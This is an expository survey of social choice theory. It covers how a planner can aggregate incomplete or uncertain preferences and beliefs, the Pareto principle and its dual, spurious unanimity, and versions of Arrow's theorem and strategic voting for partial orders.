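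The risk of filling a gap depends on where the gap comes from. If Ann and Ben have complete preferences that the planner only partly knows, a planner who guesses a weight of 0.5 when both would use 0.8 will sometimes choose the option they both like less. If Ann and Ben are undecided, filling the gap overrides no one's preference. The remaining objection is that the planner claims to know something that no one in the group does. The two-step method largely answers this objection if the planner treats the completed ranking only as a way to choose.

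### Without completeness or continuity

The theorems on sets of utility functions also rely on continuity, which excludes goods that matter only as tiebreakers. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) assumes only that each preference is a preorder satisfying independence, so utilities can be partially ordered vectors. In one example, someone doesn't rank a unit of fame against a unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one unit of the other. Money matters to them only when everything else is equal.

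They impose four conditions on the group. The first two are Pareto indifference and the Pareto principle. Under the third, the group strictly prefers x to y if everyone finds x at least as good as y and at least one person strictly prefers it. Under the fourth, which is new, the group does not find x at least as good as y if one person leaves the two unranked and everyone else finds x at least as good as y. Given these conditions, the preferences of the group and all its members can be represented on one partially ordered scale. If the population is finite, the group's utility is the sum of the individuals' utilities.

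The fourth condition lets one person's indecision block a judgement that everyone else makes. If Ann accepts weights from 0.3 to 0.6 and Ben accepts weights from 0.5 to 0.7, the planner must keep the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7, because either of them can block a narrower one.

The population may also be infinite, for example if society continues forever. If we divide the population into two parts, the group's utility is still the sum of a value for each part, but it is no longer a sum over individuals. It becomes one if each lottery gives only finitely many people any chance of existing.

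If two or more people have exactly the same order, no one has a gap that the others lack, so the fourth condition never applies and the planner may still fill a shared gap under all four conditions. The group's utility can be a sum and still have fewer gaps than its parts because people with the same order can have different representations on the common scale, and these differences can cancel out. Adding the dual principle would prevent the planner from filling any shared gap, even in an infinite population, since the two-line argument does not depend on the number of people.

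## What changes when the decision makers also hold different beliefs?

So far, Ann, Ben and the planner have agreed on the probabilities. If Ann and Ben disagree about these as well as about how good the outcomes are, a planner who respects every preference they share may have to copy one of them and ignore the other. The theorems on this problem compare acts, which here can lead to either an outcome or a lottery in each state of the world. Each person judges acts by a *prior*, a probability distribution over the states that represents their beliefs, and by a utility function that represents their tastes.

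### A compromise between two people

In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish asked whether two people who each maximise expected utility can find a compromise ranking that does so too. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, restate their theorem. Its conditions are as follows:

- The two people have different priors and different utility functions.
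- There are two prizes that both people rank in the same strict order.
- Utility is *state-independent*, meaning that a prize is worth the same in every state.
- The compromise ranks acts by expected utility, with one prior and one state-independent utility function.
- The compromise strictly prefers one act to another whenever both people do.

The only rankings that meet these conditions are the two people's own.

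An example in the 1995 paper has three prizes and two states, which we can take to be a wet summer and a dry one. Ann and Ben both value the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1, but they disagree about the middle prize and about the weather. They could try to compromise by averaging their probabilities and their utilities.

| | Ann | Ben | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a wet summer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
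| Value of the middle prize | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Wet bet: best prize if wet, worst if dry | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dry bet: middle prize if dry, worst if wet | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.2 |

Ann and Ben both strictly prefer the wet bet, but the two bets have equal value under the compromise. If the wet bet pays out in only 95% of wet summers, its three values fall to 0.095, 0.285 and 0.19. Ann and Ben still prefer it, but the dry bet now has the higher value under the compromise.

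Other averages fail too. In this example, the proof uses a version of Harsanyi's theorem for shared strict preferences, which applies to acts as well as lotteries. It implies that, for some λ from 0 to 1, the compromise must value every act at λ times Ann's expected utility plus (1 − λ) times Ben's. Applying this to the wet bet shows that the compromise's probability of a wet summer is the λ-average of 0.1 and 0.3. Applying it to getting the middle prize for certain shows that the compromise's value for that prize is the λ-average of 0.1 and 0.4.

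Now take an act that gives the middle prize if the summer is wet and the worst prize otherwise. Its value to the compromise is the product of those two averages. But it must also be the average of Ann's value, 0.1 × 0.1, and Ben's value, 0.3 × 0.4. The second figure exceeds the first by

λ(1 − λ)(0.3 − 0.1)(0.4 − 0.1) = 0.06λ(1 − λ),

which is zero only if λ is 0 or 1. The compromise is then Ben's ranking or Ann's. With more states and prizes, the same calculation works for any state and prize on which the two people disagree. If they had the same prior or the same utility function, one of the factors would always be zero and every λ would give a compromise.

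Even the two original rankings fail the slightly stronger requirement that the compromise strictly prefer one act to another if one person does and the other person finds it at least as good. For example, Ann is indifferent between the middle prize and a 10% chance of the best one, while Ben strictly prefers the middle prize. The compromise must then strictly prefer the middle prize, so it can't be Ann's ranking, and similar cases rule out Ben's.

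In the safety and speed example, a planner could complete a shared ranking by choosing any weights within a range, but here the only choices are Ann's ranking and Ben's.

### Dropping completeness

Seidenfeld and colleagues responded by allowing the compromise to leave some acts unranked against each other. They take strict preference as basic, require it to be transitive, and represent it by a set of pairs, each with a prior and a utility function. Representing the preferences that Ann and Ben share takes only two pairs, one for each person. One act is better than another when it has a higher expected utility under both pairs.

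We can't combine one person's prior with the other's utility function to form new pairs. With Ann's prior and Ben's utility function, the wet bet is worth 0.1 and the dry bet 0.36, which reverses a preference that they share. The set of pairs that agree with their shared preferences consists of two isolated points, so it isn't convex, and the usual proof by separating hyperplanes doesn't apply. The 1995 paper instead extends the partial order step by step, as in Szpilrajn's theorem, while preserving independence and a form of continuity.

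The λ-averages of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities still form a convex set, and each average respects all their shared preferences, although it doesn't correspond to a single prior and a state-independent utility function. With λ at one half, for example, the probability of a wet summer is 0.2, and the middle prize in a wet summer contributes 0.065 to the value of an act, so the prize must be worth 0.065 / 0.2 = 0.325 if the summer is wet. The same calculation gives about 0.231 if it is dry.

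Ann and Ben each think the middle prize is worth the same in every state, unlike an umbrella, which is worth more in the rain. The average gives it a higher value in a wet summer only because Ben, who likes the prize more than Ann does, also thinks a wet summer more likely.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane studied this way around the impossibility in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991). Dropping the axiom that makes utility state-independent allows a continuum of compromises, but a person's preferences then no longer determine her probabilities. In the average above, we could set the probability of a wet summer to 0.5 and adjust the utilities to compensate. The best prize would then be worth 0.4 if wet and 1.6 if dry, and the middle prize 0.13 and 0.37. Every act would keep its value, so we couldn't learn from choices between acts which probability is right. The paper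 also considers state-dependent utilities that can be identified by a method adapted from Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind. Compromises then exist only under very restrictive conditions, so compromise is again impossible in general.

State-dependence is hard to exclude completely when a ranking can have gaps. Suppose we add two judgements to the preferences that Ann and Ben share, namely that the middle prize is strictly better than a 10% chance of the best prize and strictly worse than a 40% chance of it. Ann values the middle prize at 0.1, so she is indifferent in the first comparison, and the first judgement excludes her pair. Ben values it at 0.4, so the second judgement excludes his pair for the same reason. No state-independent pair is left, even though the new ranking satisfies all five axioms that Seidenfeld and colleagues impose, two of which are meant to secure state-independence.

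Those axioms guarantee only that a ranking admits *almost state-independent* utilities. For any finite list of prizes and any ε > 0, there is a prior and a utility function that agree with the ranking, at least on acts with finitely many possible prizes, and under which the value of each listed prize varies by at most ε across a set of states with total probability at least 1 − ε. In the example, putting 99% of the weight on Ann and 1% on Ben makes the middle prize worth about 0.109 if the summer is wet and 0.102 if it is dry. The difference approaches zero as Ben's weight does, but it never disappears while both have some weight.

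### One utility function and a set of priors

Truman Bewley's model separates beliefs from tastes more cleanly. A person has one utility function u and a closed, convex set P of priors that she finds plausible. An act f is at least as good as an act g exactly when

Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every prior p in P,

where the sums run over all states s. This reverses the earlier model, in which people agreed on one probability for each outcome but had sets of utility functions. With a *Bewley preference*, a person can rank any two certain outcomes, and the gaps in her preferences come only from uncertainty about how likely the states are, as in Chu and Halpern's example of a bet on an event with two probabilities.

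In *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos, Brian Hill and Jean-Marc Tallon applied the Pareto principle to these preferences. They assume that tastes are diverse in the sense that, for each person, there are two outcomes that she ranks strictly and everyone else finds equally good. As Kurata and Nakamura state the theorem, the Pareto principle then holds if and only if two conditions are met:

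- The planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' functions plus a constant, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero.
- Every prior in the planner's set belongs to the set of each person with a positive weight.

Suppose Ann puts the probability of a wet summer between 0.2 and 0.5, and Ben puts it between 0.4 and 0.7. A planner who gives weight to both can use only probabilities from 0.4 to 0.5. If Ben's range started at 0.6, the ranges would not overlap, and the planner would have to ignore one of them. When each person has a single prior, the planner can give weight to two people only if their priors are identical.

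To see why, let p be the probability of a wet summer, and suppose the planner gives Ann some weight and considers p = 0.6 plausible. Ann is offered a bet that gains her 0.55 if the summer is dry and loses her 0.45 if it is wet, paid in outcomes that matter only to her. Her expected gain is 0.55 − p, which is positive under every prior in her set, so she accepts, and Ben is indifferent. By the Pareto principle, the planner must find the bet at least as good as no bet. But at p = 0.6 the planner expects Ann to lose 0.05 and nothing to change for Ben, so the planner can't find it at least as good.

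This is stricter than the result for people who agree on probabilities but weight safety and speed differently, where the planner's weights could fall anywhere between Ann's lowest and Ben's highest. The argument for the stricter result requires isolating one person's interests, which the diversity condition guarantees is possible. When two people have the same set of priors, the planner can keep the whole set or narrow it, even to one prior.

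### Some priors more plausible than others

A Bewley preference treats each prior as either plausible or not. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows degrees of plausibility by using José Heleno Faro's model, in which each person has a function c that gives every prior a number from zero to infinity. One act is at least as good as another if, under every prior p, its expected utility falls short of the other's by no more than c(p). The most plausible priors have c(p) = 0, so no shortfall is acceptable under them. A prior with c(p) = ∞ doesn't matter. If c takes only the values zero and infinity, the preference is a Bewley preference.

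Under the Pareto principle and the same diversity condition, the planner's most plausible priors must be most plausible for everyone with a positive weight. This makes the overlap in the 2016 theorem look fragile. Suppose Ann's set of priors gives a wet summer probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, and Ben's gives it probabilities from 0.41 to 0.61. The planner can give both people positive weight. But if they instead have degrees of plausibility that peak at exactly 0.5 for Ann and exactly 0.51 for Ben, the planner must give one of them zero weight, however similar their views are otherwise.

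The proof uses the same kind of bet as before and needs only the standard separating hyperplane theorem. This approach also gives a simpler proof of one direction of the 2016 result. The conditions in Nakamura's main theorem are necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each accept a shortfall of 2 under some prior. A planner who averages their utilities can meet the conditions but accept a shortfall of only 1, and so reject a change that both Ann and Ben accept. The conditions are also sufficient if the planner, or every individual, has a Bewley preference.

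These preferences also need not be transitive, so they may not be preorders. If Ann tolerates a loss of up to 5 under some prior, she may accept a change that loses 4 under it, and then another, but she wouldn't accept both at once because together they lose 8. Nakamura notes that a preference in this class is transitive only if it is a Bewley preference. The theorem shows how much depends on agreement about the most plausible beliefs, but it also covers groups whose members don't have a partial order in the usual sense. Requiring the planner's preference to be transitive doesn't remove the difficulty, because the planner's set of priors must still lie within everyone's most plausible priors.

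### Spurious unanimity

The dual Pareto principle creates a different problem, which arises even if everyone has the same set of priors. In an example by Kurata and Nakamura, two politicians, here called Ann and Ben, compare a reform with the status quo. The status quo gives both a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Ben −70 in state A and 30 in state B. Both think the probability of state A is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

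| Probability of state A | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −20 |

Neither Ann nor Ben can find the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform is better for Ann if the probability is above 0.7 and better for Ben if it is below 0.3. By the dual Pareto principle, the planner must not find the status quo at least as good either. But if the planner weights Ann and Ben equally, the reform brings an average loss of 20 in both states, so the status quo is better whatever probabilities the planner assigns to the states.

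Changing the weights doesn't remove the conflict. If the planner counts Ann double, we can halve her payoffs to 15 and −35. Ann still expects to gain from the reform at probability 0.8, and Ben at 0.2, but the weighted total is −40 in both states. Narrowing the range of their beliefs doesn't remove the conflict either. Even if their shared range runs only from 0.49 to 0.51, the same conflict arises with a reform where one of them gains 49 and the other loses 50 in one state, with the roles reversed in the other state.

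Kurata and Nakamura prove that this is general. They assume Bewley preferences and diverse tastes, as in the 2016 theorem. The dual Pareto principle then holds if and only if the planner's utility function is a weighted sum as before and one of these is true:

- Everyone with a positive weight has the same single prior, and the planner's set includes it.
- Only one person has a positive weight, and the planner's set includes all of that person's priors.

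If no one has a single prior, the planner must take one person's tastes and ignore everyone else's. If the planner also follows the ordinary Pareto principle, the planner's set of priors must equal that person's, making that person a dictator in beliefs as well. This is consistent with the earlier result that the two principles make the planner adopt a ranking that everyone shares. The diversity condition ensures that people with the same priors but different tastes don't share a ranking of acts.

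The agreement between Ann and Ben is an example of *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree only because their differences in tastes and beliefs cancel out. In the best-known cases, each person has a single prior. If Ann were sure that the probability of state A was 0.8 and Ben were sure that it was 0.2, both would expect to gain 10 from the reform, and the ordinary Pareto principle would favour it. In Kurata and Nakamura's version, they share the same set of probabilities, but each relies on a different part of it. No single probability makes the reform better for both.

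How far a planner should respect such agreement is disputed. If Ann and Ben are both willing to take the risk, a planner who refuses has to decide how Ann's gain compares with Ben's loss, which they never asked anyone to do. But the planner knows, without any opinion on the probabilities, that one of them will lose more than the other gains, at least if their utilities are comparable. The case for overriding them seems stronger in the version with shared priors, since there neither is confident that the reform is better, and each merely can't rule it out.

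### Restricting the principles to shared tastes

Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proposed applying the Pareto principle only to acts on which tastes agree, meaning that everyone ranks all the outcomes involved, and all mixtures of them, the same way. Kurata and Nakamura restrict the dual principle similarly. Neither restricted principle applies to the politicians' reform, because Ann prefers her outcome in state A and Ben prefers his in state B.

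The theorems for the restricted principles no longer need diverse tastes. They need only two outcomes such that everyone strictly prefers the first to the second. Under either principle, the planner's utility function is again a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, and now several people can have positive weights whatever their beliefs. The principles differ in what they require of the planner's priors:

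- Under the restricted Pareto principle, every prior in the planner's set must be a weighted average of priors taken from the individuals' sets, one from each.
- Under the restricted dual principle, for every way of taking one prior from each individual's set, the planner's set must contain some weighted average of them.

For example, suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so both prefer it only if the probability of state A is above 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Ben puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Ann can't rank the two policies, and Ben prefers the status quo. The restricted Pareto principle lets the planner use any probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, including 0.8 alone. A planner who used only 0.8 would prefer the reform, even though neither politician finds it at least as good as the status quo.

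The restricted dual principle prevents this. Ann might use 0.6 and Ben 0.3, so the planner's range must include some probability from 0.3 to 0.6, at which the reform is worse. Any range that includes such a probability also satisfies the principle for every other choice of priors. Under both principles, the planner could use 0.5 alone, which gives a complete ranking, or keep the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8. Some set of priors therefore always satisfies both principles.

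If everyone has the same set of priors, the two restricted principles together require the planner to have exactly that set. More generally, they require the planner's set to include every prior that all individuals find plausible. The restricted Pareto principle alone allows the planner to drop some of these priors, which is hard to justify because they have more support than priors that only some individuals find plausible.

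Because restricting the principles to identical tastes may exclude too many real agreements, Kurata and Nakamura also consider stronger principles, based on work by Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu, in which people imagine exchanging beliefs. The planner must find f at least as good as g if everyone does so using their own utility function and every prior in every person's set. The dual version applies when we can choose one prior from each person's set so that everyone strictly prefers g to f under all of the chosen priors. In that case, the planner must not find f at least as good as g. These principles cover some acts on which tastes differ, but they lead to the same rules for the planner as the restricted principles. They still don't cover the reform that divided the politicians, because Ben would expect to lose 50 under the prior that makes it attractive to Ann.

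Seidenfeld and colleagues considered restricting the Pareto condition, citing Isaac Levi, but decided against it. They preferred to keep every shared strict preference and accept an incomplete ranking with a set of pairs that isn't convex. The two approaches differ on whether a planner should respect a preference that people share for incompatible reasons. For the politicians' reform, the restriction seems better because it lets the planner take both sets of tastes into account. But it isn't available in Nakamura's model, where the function c depends on the scale of the utility function, so looking only at acts with shared tastes doesn't isolate beliefs. It is an open question whether some other reasonable restriction would work there.

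### When averaging beliefs gives an option no one would choose

A planner who averages the group members' beliefs can choose an act that every member would reject, even when their tastes are identical. Seidenfeld (2012), in *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*, gives an example with two medical experts and three treatment plans. The first works only if the patient doesn't have an allergy, and the second only if the patient does. Under the third, the weather in China determines which of these treatments the patient gets, and finding out about the weather costs 0.01.

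Both experts think that the allergy and the weather are independent. The first assigns a probability of 0.4 to the allergy and 0.2 to one type of weather. The second assigns them 0.6 and 0.8. A treatment that works is worth 1.

| Plan | First expert | Second expert | Average of their priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as if there is no allergy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Treat as if there is an allergy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
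| Choose by the weather | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The weather plan is best under the averaged prior because averaging makes the allergy and the weather correlated. The first expert thinks an allergy and the first type of weather are both unlikely, while the second thinks both are likely. Under the average, learning that the weather is of the first type therefore raises the probability of an allergy from 0.5 to 0.56. Each expert would reject the plan because they think the weather is irrelevant.

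The restricted Pareto principles don't exclude this choice, because they compare only two acts at a time. Neither of the other plans is better than the weather plan for both experts, so the weather plan is maximal in their shared ranking, and every comparison on which the experts agree also holds under the averaged prior. Seidenfeld concludes that a theory of consensus can't start from pairwise preferences alone. In the proposed alternative, the team's set of priors is the union of the experts' sets, with no averages added, and an option is acceptable if it is best under at least one of these priors. The team would accept either of the first two plans and, like both experts, reject the third.

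## What does Arrow's theorem say when rankings may have gaps?

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that produce a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. When all the rankings are complete, only a dictatorship meets a few modest conditions. If the group ranking may have gaps, other rules also meet them, but each gives some people a veto.

### Arrow's conditions and the majority cycle

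Maynard-Reid and Lehmann, in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, list Arrow's conditions as follows:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete preorders.
- Restricted range: the result is always a complete preorder.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
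- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences are always the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are at least two people and three options. Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second condition, as this example shows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | x | y | z |
| Ben | y | z | x |
| Cara | z | x | y |

Ann and Cara prefer x to y, Ann and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Cara prefer z to x. Majority rule therefore ranks x above y, y above z, and z above x. This is a cycle, so it is not a preorder. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the theorem as saying that any rule that meets the other conditions must produce a cycle for some combination of rankings.

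### The unanimity rule

Suppose the group may leave pairs unranked, and finds x at least as good as y exactly when everyone does. This *unanimity rule* always gives a preorder, because if everyone finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, everyone finds x at least as good as z. It satisfies unanimity and independence, and it has no dictator, since Ben can stop any of Ann's preferences from becoming the group's by disagreeing. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, point out that all this holds if the individual rankings have gaps too.

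In the example, the third person disagrees with each majority of two, so the unanimity rule leaves all three pairs unranked. This avoids a cycle but doesn't help the group choose.

Leaving a pair unranked is different from calling the two options equally good. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann give a practical reason for the distinction. If a group of friends is indifferent between two films, a passer-by's recommendation may reasonably settle the matter. If half want one film and half want the other, the same recommendation is a much weaker reason to choose.

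Any rule that follows unanimous agreement keeps the judgements of the unanimity rule and may add others. *Ordering by Unanimity* (2026) uses this fact to extend its results to majority voting and other rules. The paper deals with software applications that each rank certain operations by the order in which a system should execute them. An application may leave some pairs unranked, and the paper counts a pair as agreed if at least one application ranks it and none ranks it the opposite way. Agreement in this sense can be circular. If one application ranks x before y, a second ranks y before z, and a third ranks z before x, no two of them conflict on any pair, but no order satisfies all three. The unanimity rule avoids such cycles because a person who leaves a pair unranked blocks a judgement on it, just as an opponent does.

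### Oligarchies

An *oligarchy* is a set of people such that the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever all of them do, and never does when any of them strictly prefers the reverse. A dictator is an oligarchy with one member, and under the unanimity rule the oligarchy includes everyone.

Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, recounts two results for complete individual rankings and an incomplete group ranking. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that unanimity and independence imply an oligarchy. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman showed in 2010 that if the individual rankings have no ties, the group prefers x to y exactly when every member of the oligarchy does. John Weymark proved in 1984 that an oligarchy exists when the group ranking is a preorder.

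*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) extends the result to individual rankings with gaps. The extension requires the Pareto principle and the dual Pareto principle, which the paper calls unanimity and groundedness, and that whether the group finds x at least as good as y depends only on which people do. With three or more options and finitely many people, a rule that turns individual preorders into a group preorder meets these conditions if and only if there is a nonempty set of people such that, for every x and y, the group finds x at least as good as y exactly when everyone in the set does.

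The proof looks at which sets of people can get a judgement accepted. Write x ≥ y for "x is at least as good as y", and say that a set *wins* for x ≥ y if the group accepts this judgement when exactly the people in the set do. The argument has three steps:

1. The same sets win for every pair. Suppose C wins for x ≥ y. Let everyone accept y ≥ z, and let only the members of C accept x ≥ y and x ≥ z. The group accepts y ≥ z by the Pareto principle and x ≥ y because C wins, so by transitivity it accepts x ≥ z. Only C supports that judgement, so C wins for it too. A similar combination replaces the first option in the pair, and repeating these moves reaches every pair.
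2. If C and D win, so does their overlap. Let C accept x ≥ y and D accept y ≥ z, so that only people in both sets need accept x ≥ z. The group accepts the first two judgements and hence the third.
3. If C wins, so does any larger set D. Let everyone accept x ≥ y, C accept y ≥ z, and D accept x ≥ z. The group accepts the first two judgements and hence the third.

By the second step, the overlap of all the winning sets also wins. This overlap isn't empty, because under the dual Pareto principle the group can't accept a judgement that no one makes. By the third step, a set wins exactly when it contains the overlap, whose members are the oligarchs.

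If the group ranking had to be complete, the oligarchy could have only one member. When some people prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, a complete ranking must include at least one of the two judgements, so one side must win. But if Ann and Ben are both oligarchs, neither Ann alone nor everyone except Ann includes the whole oligarchy, so neither side can win when Ann disagrees with everyone else.

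Endriss and Grandi treat their independence condition as the same as Arrow's, but it is stronger when ties are possible. Arrow's condition lets the group distinguish between someone who strictly prefers x to y and someone who finds them equally good. Eisermann (2018), in *Arrovian Juntas*, classifies all rules that satisfy the Pareto principle and Arrow's form of independence. Apart from a trivial rule that declares all options equally good, each has an oligarchy, but outsiders can have a say when some of its members are indifferent. In one example, the oligarchs are Ann and Ben. If Ben is indifferent, Ann decides alone, but if Ann is indifferent, Ben and Cara have to agree. Eisermann also proves that every such rule for complete individual rankings extends in exactly one way to rankings with gaps, so allowing gaps adds no new rules.

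An oligarchy is more acceptable than a dictatorship if it has many members, but each member adds a veto. A rule that treats everyone alike has to make everyone a member, so one person can block a judgement that a million others share.

Two recent papers suggest that relaxing transitivity does not easily avoid the impossibility. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) requires only that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle. If the rule also treats people alike and doesn't compare utilities between them, everyone still has a kind of veto. The exact theorem concerns options that differ in who exists, where one person's presence or absence can prevent the group from preferring an option that is better for everyone else.

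Filmus considers rules that decide each pair separately and give a consistent result with high probability when people's rankings are drawn at random. A general theorem by Yaroslav Alekseev and Filmus implies that such a rule gives nearly the same results as one that is always consistent. Filmus notes that this also applies when individual rankings are complete and the group's is partial. But the known bound on how close the two rules must be is very weak, and there is no full list of the consistent rules for this case when unanimity is not required.

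### Requiring a best or a worst option

Since the unanimity rule can leave every option maximal, a group might require its ranking to be more informative. Pini and colleagues consider group rankings in which either all the maximal options are equally good or all the minimal options (those with no option strictly below them) are equally good. With finitely many options, such a ranking has a best option or a worst one. The group can choose a best option even if the ranking has gaps further down. A worst option is much less useful. For example, (1,1) is the worst of (3,1), (1,3) and (1,1), but knowing this doesn't help anyone choose between the other two.

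Pini and colleagues prove that if the group ranking must always meet this condition, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence has a *weak dictator*. Whenever this person strictly prefers x to y, the group either prefers x or leaves the pair unranked.

They present this as a generalisation of Arrow's theorem, but a weak dictator has only a veto, and under the unanimity rule everyone is a weak dictator. Every member of an oligarchy is also a weak dictator, so the oligarchy theorems already imply that at least one exists, whether or not the group ranking has a best or worst option.

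Together with the oligarchy theorem, the condition implies that one person is a dictator in the full sense. Suppose Ann and Ben are both oligarchs, and Ann's ranking of all the options is the reverse of Ben's. They block each other on every pair, so the group ranking has no best or worst option. The condition therefore allows only one oligarch, who is the dictator. Endriss and Grandi also derive a full dictatorship from their general theorem, but they use stronger axioms and require the individual rankings to have a best or worst option too.

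Endriss and Grandi also argue that the focus on best and worst options is somewhat arbitrary, because weaker requirements have the same effect. Cato (2018), in *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, requires only that the group always rank at least one pair, and shows that no normatively desirable rule meets this requirement. The group also fails it when Ann and Ben have opposite rankings.

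Pini and colleagues also identify cases in which majority voting works without weak dictators if no one has ties. In their version, x ranks above y if the people who prefer x outnumber those who prefer y or leave the pair unranked. One sufficient condition is that, however the gaps in people's rankings are filled, any three options include one that no one puts in some particular position, such as last. The cycle violates this condition because each option comes first once, second once and last once. Majority voting also works if people rank so few pairs that the group ranking can't contain a chain of three options.

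### Voting strategically

Often a group needs only a winner and not a full ranking. Two classic theorems cover this case for complete rankings without ties, at least two voters and at least three options:

- Muller–Satterthwaite: a rule is dictatorial if it picks any option that everyone ranks first, and if a winner still wins whenever no one moves it below an option it used to beat.
- Gibbard–Satterthwaite: a rule is dictatorial if every option can win and no one can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. A rule that leaves no room for such lies is *strategy-proof*.

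Pini and colleagues prove versions for partial orders without ties, where the rule returns a set of winners. They adapt the conditions to sets and conclude in both cases that there is a weak dictator, which here means someone who always has at least one of her maximal options among the winners. This conclusion is also mild. A rule that returns every option that is maximal for someone satisfies their version of the Muller–Satterthwaite conditions, and it makes everyone a weak dictator and no one a dictator.

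Defining a successful lie is harder when voters can't rank all the results. Under the 2009 definition, a rule is strategy-proof if every change a voter can cause by lying meets two conditions. Each winner that drops out must be better than, or unranked against, every winner that stays. Each new winner must be worse than at least one old winner and better than none.

The unanimity rule fails this test. Suppose Ann and Cara prefer x to y and leave z unranked against both, while Ben ranks x first, y second and z third. All three agree only that x is better than y, so x and z win. If Ben pretends to leave every pair unranked, y wins as well, and he prefers y to z.

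This example uses the same rankings as one in Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2006), *Strategic voting when aggregating partially ordered preferences*, but with Ben's true and false rankings swapped. In the 2006 example, Ben truly has no view, and y drops out when he reports ranking it second, above z. The 2006 definition of strategy-proofness forbids this because he has raised y relative to z. The 2009 definition allows it because a voter with no view doesn't gain from losing y.

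Ben's ranking alone doesn't determine whether he gains by lying in the first version. Suppose the group picks one of the winners at random, and Ben's utility is 1 for x, u for y and 0 for z. His expected utility is 1/2 if he is honest and (1 + u)/3 if he lies, so he gains by lying only if u is above 1/2.

*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) distinguishes two standards for such cases. Both compare lotteries using every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. The strong standard, which follows Gibbard (1977), requires the honest result to be at least as good as anything the voter could get by lying. The weak standard requires only that no lie give a strictly better result. Ben's lie violates the strong standard but not the weak one, because the two lotteries are unranked for him. The weak standard seems more suitable for ruling out lies that a voter has a clear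 reason to tell. The strong one also protects against voters whose exact utilities make lying worthwhile.

### When everyone submits the same order

These difficulties arise only when people submit different rankings, such as different completions of one partial order. If everyone submits the same partial order, the Pareto principle and its dual already require the group to adopt it.

Earlier, a planner who followed only the Pareto principle could fill a gap that Ann and Ben shared. A rule that has to work for every combination of partial orders can't fill such a gap if it satisfies unanimity and independence, even without the dual Pareto principle. To see why, suppose the group finds x at least as good as y when everyone leaves them unranked. In each of four cases, everyone makes the same single judgement about x, y and z and leaves the other two pairs unranked. By independence, the group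 ranks a pair the same way in every case where everyone leaves that pair unranked.

| Everyone's only judgement | What we already know about the group | What follows by transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| y is better than z | x is at least as good as y | x is better than z |
| z is better than y | x is better than z | x is better than y |
| y is better than x | x is better than z | y is better than z |
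| z is better than x | y is better than z | y is better than x |

When everyone leaves x and y unranked, the second and fourth results contradict each other about the group's view of x and y, so the group must leave them unranked as well.

This also conflicts with the requirement that the group's ranking have a best or worst option. If everyone leaves every pair unranked, the group must do the same, and its ranking has neither. So if voters can submit any partial order, no rule meets all of Pini and colleagues' conditions, not even a dictatorship. Endriss and Grandi's version avoids this by restricting the individual rankings too.

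Strategic voting isn't a problem under the unanimity rule when everyone really has the same partial order. If the others are honest, Ann's lie can only remove judgements from the group ranking, so it can add winners but can't eliminate any. With finitely many options, Ann truly ranks each new winner below some existing winner and above none, so she has nothing to gain by lying.

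## Does agreeing on part of the ranking remove the impossibility?

Arrow's theorem assumes that people may submit any rankings. Suppose instead that everyone has a complete ranking without ties, and that each ranking completes the same known partial order. The group needs a complete ranking too. Whether it can have one without a dictator depends on which pairs of options the shared order leaves unranked.

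### Orders of width two

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing whom to hire from two logicians, a and b, and two ethicists, c and d. They all agree that a is better than b and c is better than d, but they have no agreed way to compare logicians with ethicists. The shared order has width two, because any three candidates include two from the same field.

| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ann | a, c, d, b |
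| Ben | c, a, b, d |
| Cara | a, b, c, d |
| Majority on each pair | a, c, b, d |

No one submitted the majority ranking, but it still completes the shared order, because a majority vote keeps every judgement that all the voters agree on.

With an odd number of voters, majority voting can't produce a cycle under any shared order of width two or less. Any three options include two that the shared order ranks, say x above y. If z is the third option, each voter's ranking must be x y z, x z y or z x y. A cycle in one direction needs a majority for y over x, but no one prefers y to x. A cycle in the other direction needs a majority for y over z and a majority for z over x. Only voters with the ranking x y z prefer y to z, and only voters with the ranking z x y prefer z to x. Any two majorities share at least one voter, but no voter has both rankings, so this cycle is impossible too.

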